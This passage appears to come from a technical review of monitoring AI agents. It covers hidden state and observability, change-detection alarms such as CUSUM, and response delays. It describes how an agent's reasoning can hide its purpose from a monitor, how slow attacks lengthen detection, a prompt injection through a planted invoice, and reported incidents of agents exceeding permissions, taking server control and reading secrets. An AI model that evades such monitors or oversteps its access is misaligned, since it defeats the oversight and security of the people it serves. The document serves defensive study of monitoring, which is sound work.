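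Agents have several such influences. If a developer passes on the reasoning only in encrypted form, the window contains text that the company's monitor never receives. The agent may then be observable to the developer but not to the company. Reasoning that never becomes text would be a harder case. Liu and colleagues prove that if a model feeds a list of numbers back into itself instead of choosing a word, its output may fail to determine its state, no matter how many steps it takes. The proof shows that such models are possible but doesn't establish how common they are.

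Some models, such as Mamba, are designed to compress the text they have read into a hidden state, a set of numbers that they update at every token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes observability in such a model as high when the hidden state shows strongly in the output scores, which makes observability a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property.

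External memory carries state from one session to the next, so a note the agent saved last week is part of the state before today's session begins. Liu and colleagues tested a crude form of memory, in which a blend of the m most probable next tokens replaces the hidden prompt after each step. They assumed that the reader knew the starting prompt and lacked only m, which ranged from 1 to 20. About 80% of the internal trajectories still gave the same text for GPT-2, and about 30% did for LLaMA-2-7B. Memory kept in ordinary files is much easier to track, because the harness can log every read and write.

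Each sub-agent adds its own state to the system. When the coding agent hands the search for old invoices to a second agent, that agent has its own context window and may return only a summary. If the harness logs only the first agent's messages, the log will omit what the second agent read and any process it left running.

An observer with access to the model's activations can recover some of this hidden state. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different texts give different activations in transformers, the usual architecture for language models. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two texts with the same activations, and their algorithm reconstructs the exact input. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the proof holds under certain conditions, which GPT-2 meets, and that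 the remaining difficulty is reconstructing the text efficiently. Someone with the activations could therefore recover a system prompt that the output does not reveal.

A party with access to the activations usually has the input text too, but lacks the model's interpretation of it. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) try to extract this interpretation as simple propositions, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist". They hypothesize that a model represents its context faithfully even when its answer is unfaithful to that context. If this holds for the coding agent, a probe might show that the agent has registered the invoice as a source of instructions, even if its reasoning doesn't mention this.

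An outsider who sees only an agent's actions has much less information about its state. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* explains that several states can lead to the same action, and that a steadily running system produces actions that vary little. When the researchers added an outside estimator's accuracy to the training reward, the controller's actions revealed its state significantly better. A developer could in principle reward a coding agent in the same way, but these results come from control policies, not language models.

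### Behaviours that a monitor cannot separate

The same limit can be stated without equations for the agent. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, preprint, October 2026) describes any observer by the situations it cannot tell apart. Situations that give the observer the same reading form a cell, and the cells form a partition. Anything the observer computes from its readings is the same for every situation in a cell, so a new threshold or a more elaborate analysis of the same readings cannot separate two behaviours in one cell.

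Mahran illustrates this with a judge who marks worked solutions. Each solution ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final digit sorts them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution, and so cannot find the flawed ones however long the marking scheme is. A second judge who looks only at the reasoning sorts them into two groups. The two judges can tell all 20 solutions apart only by combining their results.

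Arigbabu's entropy is the same kind of monitor as the first judge. It gives a reading of 1.5 bits for both the harmless night and the session with four uploads, and adding the list of tool names would distinguish them. A second monitor that computes the entropy from another copy of the log would add nothing. An additional monitor helps only if it distinguishes at least one pair of behaviours that the existing monitors cannot. A probe can also give the same reading for different activations, so finding nothing rules out a dangerous state only if the probe loses no information about the activations.

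The problem is harder when the agent writes one of the records itself, as it does with its reasoning. Mahran's remedy is a channel that the agent does not control. The agent can then pass off one situation as another only if all the other channels read the same in both. If it writes that it is saving a backup to the company's own storage while it uploads the archive elsewhere, the kernel's record of the real destination contradicts it. But if it writes that it opened the customer file to check a date format when it was actually collecting customers' addresses, nothing contradicts the reasoning, because the kernel records the same file access for either purpose.

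This result holds under two conditions. The monitor must compare the channels with one another, since a kernel log exposes nothing unless the monitor checks it against the agent's reasoning. The agent must also be unable to alter the other channels, which rules out any log it has permission to write.

Most of the theory follows directly from its definitions, and Mahran says its empirical predictions still need to be tested. The theory treats an observer's cells as exact, but a real monitor may distinguish two behaviours only most of the time. It also assumes that an agent carries nothing over from one test to the next, which is false for an agent with memory. For monitoring, the theory is most useful as a check on designs, because it requires an engineer to name two behaviours that matter and find the signal that differs between them.

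### The finite-memory claim

*Reconstructive Authority Model* (Fernandez, 2026) makes the broader impossibility claim that any governance system with finite memory and local observation leaves some path to a violation that nobody can detect until the violation has happened. Every real monitor has finite memory, so a proof would limit what any of them could guarantee. Fernandez credits the proof to *From Admission to Invariants*, an earlier paper in the same series.

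That paper's main theorem concerns a yes-or-no flag, g, from a rule checker. The checker tests each action separately against fixed rules, such as a list of banned tools, and ignores patterns across the trajectory. Let A₀ be the set of trajectories that count as normal when viewed as a whole, for example by their mix of tools. The theorem states that no function of g can determine whether a trajectory belongs to A₀. The paper contains no theorem about finite memory.

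The proof takes a normal and an abnormal trajectory, both consisting only of permitted actions. The flag is 0 for both, so nothing computed from the flag can distinguish them. In Mahran's terms, the two trajectories lie in the same cell.

This works only if some abnormal trajectory contains only permitted actions, which the theorem's stated conditions don't guarantee. They require only that some trajectories are normal and some are not. If "normal" meant "uses no banned tool", these conditions would hold and the flag would identify normal behaviour perfectly. The proof therefore also assumes that a trajectory can be abnormal as a whole even when every action in it is permitted. That is plausible for AI agents, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

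The argument does not depend on memory, and the monitor that Fernandez proposes as a remedy needs little. It stores how often the agent used each tool in its first 50 steps and how many times agents had typically passed a task on to other agents. It then measures how far later behaviour departs from this snapshot. In three 300-step simulations, the tools or the delegation shifted gradually from step 50 on. The monitor's score crossed its threshold between 80 and 208 steps later, while the rule checker raised no flag; none of the six simulated tools was on the banned list. In six runs on a real agent framework, with a scripted tool selector in place of a language model, detection took 126 steps on average.

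The assumption about rule checkers also doesn't hold for all of them. Fernandez writes that all the practical enforcement mechanisms he knows of check actions one at a time, but the runtime monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* checks properties against the whole trace. To enforce "no upload after a read from the customer folder", a monitor needs to store only a single bit recording whether the agent has read from the folder.

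Finite memory also limits what a monitor can track. With k bits, it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ histories, so a ten-bit monitor cannot keep an exact count of more than 1,023 uploads in a session. But storage is cheap, and failing to collect a signal at all is likely to be a much bigger problem.

*Reconstructive Authority Model* has its own theorem, but the theorem assumes that part of the relevant state is always unmeasured and then considers a case in which that part makes the action wrong. Fernandez concludes that a system should halt when it lacks information an action requires, which is a form of runtime assurance. The supporting experiment is a synthetic simulation.

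The two papers establish that, in a real deployment, checks on single actions miss misuse that shows only in the pattern of many actions. They don't establish that every monitor must miss some violation. A violation can also be detected before it happens, since a checkpoint that holds the upload can recognise it from the request.

### Estimating a partly visible state

Most signals narrow down the state without determining it, so the monitor has to work with probabilities. Suppose 1% of the coding agent's sessions are off-task, meaning the agent is pursuing something other than the developer's request. Suppose also that an upload to an unfamiliar address occurs in 40% of off-task sessions and 2% of normal ones, so it is 20 times as likely when the agent is off-task.

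Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 are off-task, and 40 of these show the signal. Of the 9,900 normal sessions, 198 show it. The probability that a session with the signal is off-task is therefore 40/238, or about 17%. Bayes' rule gives the same result in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the signal if off-task / probability of the signal if normal)

The old odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 99, which is again 17%. A second, independent signal of the same strength raises the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80%. The probability that should trigger an alarm depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks cause.

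The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only one session in 1,000 is off-task, the same two signals raise the probability that a session is off-task to about 2% after the first and 29% after both. The absence of a signal is weak evidence here. The first signal is missing from 60% of off-task sessions and 98% of normal ones, so its absence lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.6%.

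The second multiplication by 20 is correct only if the signals are independent within each group of sessions. Suppose that the harness log and the kernel log each raise a warning about the same upload. The second warning was almost certain once the first had appeared, so it says hardly anything new about the agent. For the second signal, the monitor needs the ratio

probability of signal 2 given signal 1, if off-task / probability of signal 2 given signal 1, if normal

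If signal 2 follows signal 1 in 95% of off-task sessions and 70% of normal ones, this ratio is about 1.4, and the probability rises from 17% to about 22%. A monitor that wrongly multiplied the odds by 20 again would report 80%, and a third copy of the same warning would raise that to 99%. Two language models that read the same transcript may well make the same mistakes, so treating their verdicts as independent risks the same error.

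Updating also has to allow for changes in the agent's state. The agent may be on-task at step 10 and open the planted invoice at step 11. At each step, a monitor can predict the new state from the old one, then correct the prediction with the latest signal. The prediction might, for instance, add a small chance that a normal session has just gone wrong. Kalman's filter does the same for the data-copying example. If the last estimate was 300 megabytes copied, at a rate of 40 per step, the filter predicts 340. If the log then shows 360 and the filter gives the prediction and the reading equal weight, the new estimate is 350.

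Engineers can check such an estimator only where they know the true state. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) therefore uses a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. After each symbol, researchers can calculate the exact probability of each hidden state. A simple probe on a transformer that had learned to predict these symbols recovered one hidden quantity with an R² of about 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Researchers have no such reference for ordinary language, because nobody knows the model's true internal belief. For the coding agent, confirmed attacks may be too rare to establish a figure such as the 40% above.

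Updating cannot distinguish two behaviours in the same cell. Each signal is equally likely under both, so every likelihood ratio equals 1, and a session that started with a 1% probability of being off-task still has that probability after 10,000 steps.

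## Deciding when to raise an alarm

A monitor that updates its estimate of the agent's state after every step still needs a rule for when to act. Most single steps are weak evidence, since an unfamiliar address, for example, may belong to a new supplier. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but gives a compromised agent more time. Factory engineers faced the same trade-off when deciding whether a machine had drifted out of adjustment, and the statistical methods they used are now called change detection.

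In the standard setup, the monitor computes one score per step. The scores follow one probability distribution, f₀, while the agent behaves normally, and another, f₁, once it starts behaving badly at some unknown step. Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. The false-alarm run length is the average number of steps of normal behaviour before a false alarm, and the detection delay is the number of steps from the start of bad behaviour to the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens both.

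### The cumulative-sum rule

E. S. Page published the best-known detector, the cumulative-sum rule or CUSUM, in 1954. It keeps a running total W and updates it with each new score x:

W = max(0, W + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

The fraction is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, and adding the logarithms of these ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. W increases when a score is more typical of bad behaviour than of normal behaviour, and decreases when it is less typical. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

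Suppose a suspicion score x is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 during ordinary work and 1 after an attack begins. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then simplifies to x − 0.5. In the following session, the threshold is 4 and the coding agent starts to follow the planted invoice at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
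| Score x | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| x − 0.5 | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at step 9, the fifth bad step. None of the scores is unusual by itself, since normal work produces a score of 2.1 or more about once in 56 steps.

The reset to zero matters most in long sessions. In normal work the total falls by 0.5 per step on average, so without the reset it would stand near −500 after 1,000 steps. An attack that raised it by 0.5 per step would then take another 1,000 steps to bring it back to zero.

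CUSUM is less useful when a single step can do the damage. In the earlier example, an upload to an unfamiliar address was 50 times as likely under compromise, so each such upload adds ln 50, or 3.9, to the score, and every other step subtracts 0.05. A threshold of 9.2 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 steps before a false alarm, but the score typically doesn't cross it until the third upload. The company therefore still needs a checkpoint that can hold the first upload.

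Engineers who don't know f₀ and f₁ often use a simpler version, W = max(0, W + x − μ₀ − K), where μ₀ is the normal mean. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) explains that K is half the smallest shift the engineer wants to detect quickly, and that the threshold is set to give the desired run length. With a normal mean of 0 and a shift of 1, the amount added to W at each step is again x − 0.5.

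### The shortest possible delay

After the change, each step adds to W, on average, the KL divergence between f₁ and f₀. A false-alarm run length of γ steps requires a threshold of about ln γ. The delay is therefore roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / KL

In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, to a first approximation, no detector can do better than this as γ grows. He measured delay in the worst case, across all possible change times and all possible scores before the change. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure when the scores are independent and both distributions are known.

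For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift in the mean. A shift of one standard deviation gives a divergence of 0.5. With a run length of 10,000 steps, whose natural log is 9.21, the delay is 9.21/0.5, or about 18 steps. A shift of 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.02 and a delay of about 460 steps. Making the shift five times smaller makes the delay 25 times longer, so an attacker can delay detection by working slowly.

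Even with a run length of 10,000 steps, a large deployment can set off thousands of false alarms a day. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, measured a median of 1.53 seconds between the actions of a small coding agent. If 1,000 agents worked at that pace around the clock, they would take about 56 million steps a day and set off about 5,600 false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take nearly 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

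Because the delay depends only on the logarithm of the run length, a much longer run length costs surprisingly little.

| Shift in the score | KL divergence | Delay at 5,600 false alarms a day | Delay at one false alarm a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.5 | 18 steps (28 seconds) | 36 steps (55 seconds) |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.02 | 460 steps (12 minutes) | 890 steps (23 minutes) |

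The last column is probably too optimistic. Its figures depend on the company knowing how normal scores behave down to events that happen once in 56 million steps, but real work includes database migrations, outages and other rare events that look nothing like an average night. Run length and delay are also hard to measure. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) reports that the obvious estimates of both have substantial bias and variance. For example, a session that ends after 200 steps without an alarm shows only that the run length in that case was more than 200.

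### How close a real detector comes

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, compared real detectors with Lorden's bound. The detectors had to notice, token by token, when a language model started to make things up. The test data were 2,700 generated texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. Of these texts, 943 contained at least one such passage. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the model's own token probabilities and signals of whether the text follows from its source.

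Itkin estimated the KL divergence between these measurements in faithful and in hallucinated text at about 3.5. If false alarms are an average of 100 tokens apart, the lower bound on detection delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower.

| Detector, at a run length of 100 tokens | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
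| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The learned CUSUM replaces the log-likelihood ratio with the output of a small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order and retains information from earlier ones. It was the fastest, but it missed three quarters of the onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay to the end of the text, the average delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. A hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often comes after the passage has ended.

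A run length of 100 tokens is not a strict standard either. If false alarms came at a steady rate, about 70% of clean 120-token texts would set off at least one.

Most of the learned CUSUM's advantage over the linear classifier came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from adding up evidence across tokens. The remaining gap is also mainly due to the score. Itkin estimates that the learned score captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token in the measurements, so the predicted delay is 5.9 tokens. The rest of the gap comes from the strong correlation between neighbouring scores and the shortness of the texts. Rescaling the score can't help, and adding informative measurements didn't help either. The measurements for faithful and hallucinated text differ more in spread than in average, but a running total mostly detects differences in average.

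The bound of 1.3 tokens is rough because it treats the measurements as independent and normally distributed; another estimation method gave 1.6. The result also comes from a single-author preprint on one dataset, and it concerns text, not tool calls. But the same problem could affect an agent monitor, because compressing a detailed record into one suspicion score can lose most of the evidence before CUSUM is applied.

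### CUSUM alarms on working agents

Dubey (2026) ran CUSUM on agents that used tools in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The data cover 2,823 runs across three agent frameworks, with three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey's main monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, and CUSUM adds up how far each step departs from the prediction. The monitor keeps separate totals for the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and data about the actions. It raises an alarm when the largest total passes a threshold, which Dubey set so that about 5% of healthy validation runs would exceed it.

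That threshold didn't work on another model. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and ranked failing runs above healthy ones barely more often than chance. It worked well again once Dubey recalibrated it on the new model. A company that swaps the model behind its coding agent should expect to recalibrate its alarms.

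Many failures were also too short for CUSUM. In a collection of 771 failed runs assembled by other researchers, 61% ended within three steps of the first sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 4.8% of the failures. It caught about half of those that lasted nine steps or more, but these made up 7% of the total. Lorden's formula helps explain why. To detect a change within three steps while averaging 10,000 steps between false alarms, CUSUM would need the score to shift by about 2.5 standard deviations.

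For some failures, a simple check worked better than a statistical monitor. In one comparison, a program used the agent's tool results to recompute the total the agent had reported. This caught 60% of failures, or 96% with a second check that the agent had made every required call, and raised no false alarms on 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Such a check is possible only where a program can work out the right answer. Also, most of the failures in this comparison were malfunctions that Dubey injected, not attacks.

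### Counting steps or seconds

CUSUM updates its score once per observation, regardless of how much time has passed since the last one. Many monitors instead let their score decay with time, for example with a half-life of a few minutes, so that older problems count less. The two approaches are equivalent if observations arrive at a fixed rate, but an agent may act every second in a fast tool loop and every few minutes when a person has to approve each command.

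Modgil tested how the time between an agent's actions affects a monitor by replaying 20 recorded trajectories with different gaps between actions. In each trajectory, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The simplest monitor in the study adds 0.15 to its score whenever an action ends in an error. The score halves every 150 seconds, can't exceed 1, and triggers an alarm at 0.7 or above. With no gap, the score crossed the threshold in all 20 trajectories and then stayed above it almost permanently. With gaps of 60 seconds or more, it never reached the threshold.

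Simple arithmetic explains the silence. Over 60 seconds the score shrinks by a factor of 2^(−60/150), or 0.758. If every action is an error, the score levels off at the value s where each new error exactly replaces what has decayed:

s = 0.758 · s + 0.15, so s = 0.15 / 0.242 ≈ 0.62

This is below 0.7, so the monitor raises no alarm even if every action fails. By the same formula, it can't raise an alarm once the gap between actions exceeds about 52 seconds. With a gap of 1.53 seconds, the score hardly decays between actions, and in a long enough session one error in every 30 actions would bring its average up to about 0.7.

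A more elaborate monitor, which models the agent's "frustration" with the same half-life and threshold, behaved similarly.

| Seconds between actions | Trajectories that ever reached the threshold, of 20 | Trajectories in near-constant alarm afterwards, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 |
| 15 | 14 | 2 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

A CUSUM that counted steps gave the same alarms whatever the gap between actions, because its formula doesn't include clock time. But it too spent much of a typical trajectory in alarm, because it subtracted an allowance of 0.10 per action while the agents' error rates ranged from 9% to 64%. Someone still has to set the allowance to match normal behaviour.

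Modgil recommends an alarm that fires only when the score rises past 0.7 and can fire again only after the score has dropped below 0.5. This alarm fired at most three times per trajectory at any speed, but it solves only the problem of constant alarms. At long gaps the score never reached 0.7, so this version didn't fire either.

None of the alarms matched human judgements of when to intervene. Modgil could test this on only one trajectory with human labels. In earlier work, three trained annotators had agreed on the right moments only slightly more often than chance, so it isn't clear that there was a correct moment to find.

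The paper is a single-author preprint with published errata. Its 1.53-second figure comes from only 65 gaps in five runs of a loop built on GPT-5.4-mini, a small and fast model. One erratum withdraws the general claim that coding agents work fast enough to cause the constant alarm. A companion study found that a production harness with larger models acts more slowly, and that its shorter sessions ended before the score could build up. Slower agents would trigger proportionally fewer false alarms than the 5,600 a day.

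### Sessions that end

Average run length is an awkward standard for an agent that stops after 200 steps. The company would rather know the chance of a false alarm in a session, which is roughly 2% at an average run length of 10,000 steps. If sessions have no fixed length, the chance grows with every step, and a CUSUM with a constant threshold will raise a false alarm in any session that goes on long enough.

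Huang and Veeravalli keep this chance below a chosen level δ by raising the threshold as the session goes on. One version of their rule sets the threshold at step n to

h(n) = ln(1.64 · n² / δ)

For a 1% chance of a false alarm, this gives a threshold of 9.7 at step 10 and 18.9 at step 1,000. The guarantee holds for sessions of any length, but an attack late in a long session takes about twice as long to detect as one near the start. Huang and Veeravalli also prove that any detector with such a guarantee must have a delay that grows at least logarithmically with the session's length.

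A related method tests whether the session as a whole is going well or badly. *E-valuator* (2025) does this with the scores that a verifier, such as a second language model, gives an agent's work after each step. For each new score, it calculates a likelihood ratio comparing how probable the score is in bad and good sessions, and it multiplies these ratios over the whole session without resetting. The product starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average in a good session, so the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. More generally, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that a threshold of 1/α keeps the chance of wrongly flagging a good session at or below α, however long the session lasts. The guarantee is exact only if the score distributions for good and bad sessions are known, and in practice they are estimated from past sessions.

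*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the gambling idea to stop hopeless runs of a coding agent early. The monitor learns readable rules from past trajectories. A rule might be "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails". Suppose this rule applies in 20% of steps in a normal run. The monitor could multiply its money by 2.5 whenever the rule applies and by 0.625 whenever it doesn't. This bet is fair because the expected multiplier in a normal run is 0.2 · 2.5 + 0.8 · 0.625 = 1. If the rule applied four steps in a row, the monitor would multiply its money by about 39.

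On SWE-bench tasks with a small model, the learned monitor saved 34% of the tokens. The share of correct results among the runs it let finish rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages would fit a test with only 22 successful runs, of which the monitor stopped 3, so the 13.6% figure may be quite uncertain.

Without a reset, these products have the same weakness as the plain running total. If the coding agent works normally for 500 steps and then opens the planted invoice, the gambler has lost almost everything before evidence of a problem appears. Tests of whole sessions are therefore better suited to agents that go wrong early, and CUSUM to a sudden change in a session that began well.

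### When nobody knows what normal looks like

A newly released agent has no history to estimate f₀ from. Conformal martingales, which Vladimir Vovk developed for this kind of problem, use only the order of the scores. The monitor ranks each new score among all the scores so far. As long as nothing changes, every rank is equally likely, whatever the scores' distribution, so the monitor can place fair bets on the ranks.

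For example, the monitor can multiply its money by 1/(2√p) after each score, where p is the share of scores so far that are at least as high as the newest one. The highest of 100 scores has p = 0.01 and multiplies the money by 5, while the lowest has p = 1 and halves it. If the ranks are random, the factors average about 1. A run of unusually high scores makes the money grow quickly.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that older versions of this method can be very slow. If they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, their delay can grow in proportion to the number of normal steps before the change. If they instead guarantee a run length of γ, the delay can grow with √γ. The paper's version starts a new bet at every step and combines the results. Its delay approaches ln(γ)/KL, which is the delay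 of a monitor that knew both distributions from the start. For a run length of 10,000, √γ is 100 and ln γ is about 9.2.

This holds only if a long stretch of normal behaviour precedes the attack. If the attack begins at step 10, the monitor has very few normal steps to compare it with, and bad steps soon make up most of the pool it ranks new steps against.

The theory also assumes that the scores are independent, but an agent's scores are not. For example, a test run is more likely just after an edit than just after another test run. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each score depends on the ones before it. A company could also rank whole sessions against one another, because sessions are closer to independent, but it would then notice a problem only after a session had ended.

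### Choosing between a cheap and a costly monitor

A language model that reads the agent's reasoning at every step may be the best monitor available but too expensive to run all the time. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) extends CUSUM to choose at each step between a cheap and an expensive source of evidence. For the coding agent, the cheap source might be a probe or a simple score computed from tool calls.

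The monitor starts with the high-resource source, the only one that can trigger the alarm, and adds up evidence as usual. If the total drops below zero, the agent looks normal, and the monitor switches to the low-resource source. It switches back when evidence from that source has brought the total above zero again, or after a fixed maximum number of steps. The further the total dropped, the more low-resource evidence the monitor needs to switch back.

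A threshold of ln γ still guarantees a run length of at least γ. Compared with using the costly source at every step, the worst-case delay grows only by a constant that doesn't depend on the threshold. The maximum number of consecutive steps using the cheap source may account for most of that constant. Lubenia and Banerjee simulated a cheap source that shifted by 0.75 standard deviations and a costly one that shifted by 1.

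| Share of normal steps that use the costly source | Maximum cheap steps in a row |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 1% | 200 |

When it used each source half the time, the method detected changes faster than a monitor that chose between the sources by coin toss. Using the more resource-intensive source on only 1% of steps could lengthen the worst-case delay by about 200 steps, or about five minutes for an agent that acts every 1.53 seconds.

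The proof assumes that the change shows up in both sources. If an attack leaves the tool-call score unchanged, the costly monitor runs again only by chance or when the limit on steps that use only the cheap monitor is reached. A company that doubts its cheap monitor should keep that limit low.

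## How delay limits correction

After CUSUM raises an alarm, the coding agent keeps uploading while someone reads the alarm, decides what to do and does it. The total delay that matters for feedback runs from when the agent's behaviour changes to when an intervention takes effect.

### A delay budget for the coding agent

Developers publish little about how fast they respond to alarms from their monitors. In its technical report on the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its reasoning monitors flag something concerning. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI gives no measured times for either target. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is less specific, saying that a serious signal now pages someone "in minutes, any day of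 the week".

The budget below uses OpenAI's targets for the steps people carry out. The evidence figure comes from the earlier example of 1,000 agents that together produce one false alarm a day. The other figures are assumptions.

| Part of the delay | Time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging the step | 1 second | Assumption |
| Scoring it | 4 seconds | Assumption, for a language model as monitor |
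| Gathering evidence | 55 seconds | 36 steps at 1.53 seconds each |
| Waiting for a reviewer | 30 minutes | OpenAI's target |
| Deciding | 30 minutes | OpenAI's target |
| Making the intervention take effect | 1 minute | Assumption |
| Total | 62 minutes | About 2,400 steps of the agent |

Human response accounts for 97% of the total delay, so a faster probe would make almost no difference. If the monitor paused the session without waiting for a person, the total delay would fall to two minutes. The time spent gathering evidence would then matter a great deal, especially for an attack that shifts the score by only 0.2 standard deviations and takes 23 minutes to detect.

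### Delays in two real incidents

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum. According to The Tech Portal's *Rogue Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data to engineers* (2026), a colleague had an in-house agent analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. The engineer who had asked followed the advice, which gave other engineers access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta restored the correct access after about two hours.

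Neither The Tech Portal nor NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* says which signal revealed the mistake, so the two hours can't be divided into detection time and repair time. A Meta spokesperson quoted by NDTV said the agent had only answered a question. A monitor on the agent's tool calls would have recorded a forum post, but the harmful change appeared in the company's access settings under a human's name.

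The Hugging Face breach is much better documented. The agents were taking OpenAI's hacking test with some safeguards switched off, so they were not deployed. But the people responding to the alarms faced the same decisions they would have faced with deployed agents.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep, in which a program probes machines for open network services. On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
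| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes an internal package server unavailable. Responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it, take it offline and revoke credentials |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. The next day, agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal secrets to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
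| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool at OpenAI reports unusual identity-related API calls |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere |

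The time of the last action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The rest of the table follows OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

Hugging Face detected the attack when a language model that sorts its security alerts connected several of them. The alerts had come earlier, but as noze explains, nobody had raised their severity. It isn't clear exactly when the model connected them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests the 13th or shortly before. About 46 hours passed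 between the first command and the last recorded action, and the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of servers.

Inside OpenAI, the alert about identity-related calls on 19 July led to the shutdown, but responders did not begin to stop the runs until five and a half hours later. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and gained full control of the machine underneath the package server. The signal that connected the two incidents came from Hugging Face. When asked to replace the credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

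The longest delay began when staff decided not to stop the run after an alert on 27 June, 22 days before the shutdown, although they had correctly traced the alert to the agents. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, since the agents found a new route to the internet soon after the repairs of early July. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but a page helps only if the person who receives it stops the agents. The new 30-minute rule may matter more than the new monitor because it makes pausing the default when a severe alarm is unresolved.

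### How much delay a feedback loop can tolerate

Suppose the coding agent has introduced a faulty billing setting, and the affected jobs copy the setting to further jobs. The number of faulty jobs, x, grows at rate p. A clean-up program repairs jobs at a rate proportional to the number in its latest report, which is d minutes old:

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t−d)

With no delay, any repair strength k greater than p works, because x then shrinks at the rate k − p. With a delay, a large k makes the program overshoot, because it keeps repairing at full strength after most of the faults have gone.

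Between corrections that die out and corrections that grow, there is a borderline case in which x swings up and down forever with the same size. To find it, engineers substitute x = e^(iωt), an oscillation with frequency ω, and separate the real and imaginary parts:

p = k·cos(ωd)

ω = k·sin(ωd)

Dividing the second equation by the first and rearranging gives

tan(ωd) / (ωd) = 1 / (p·d)

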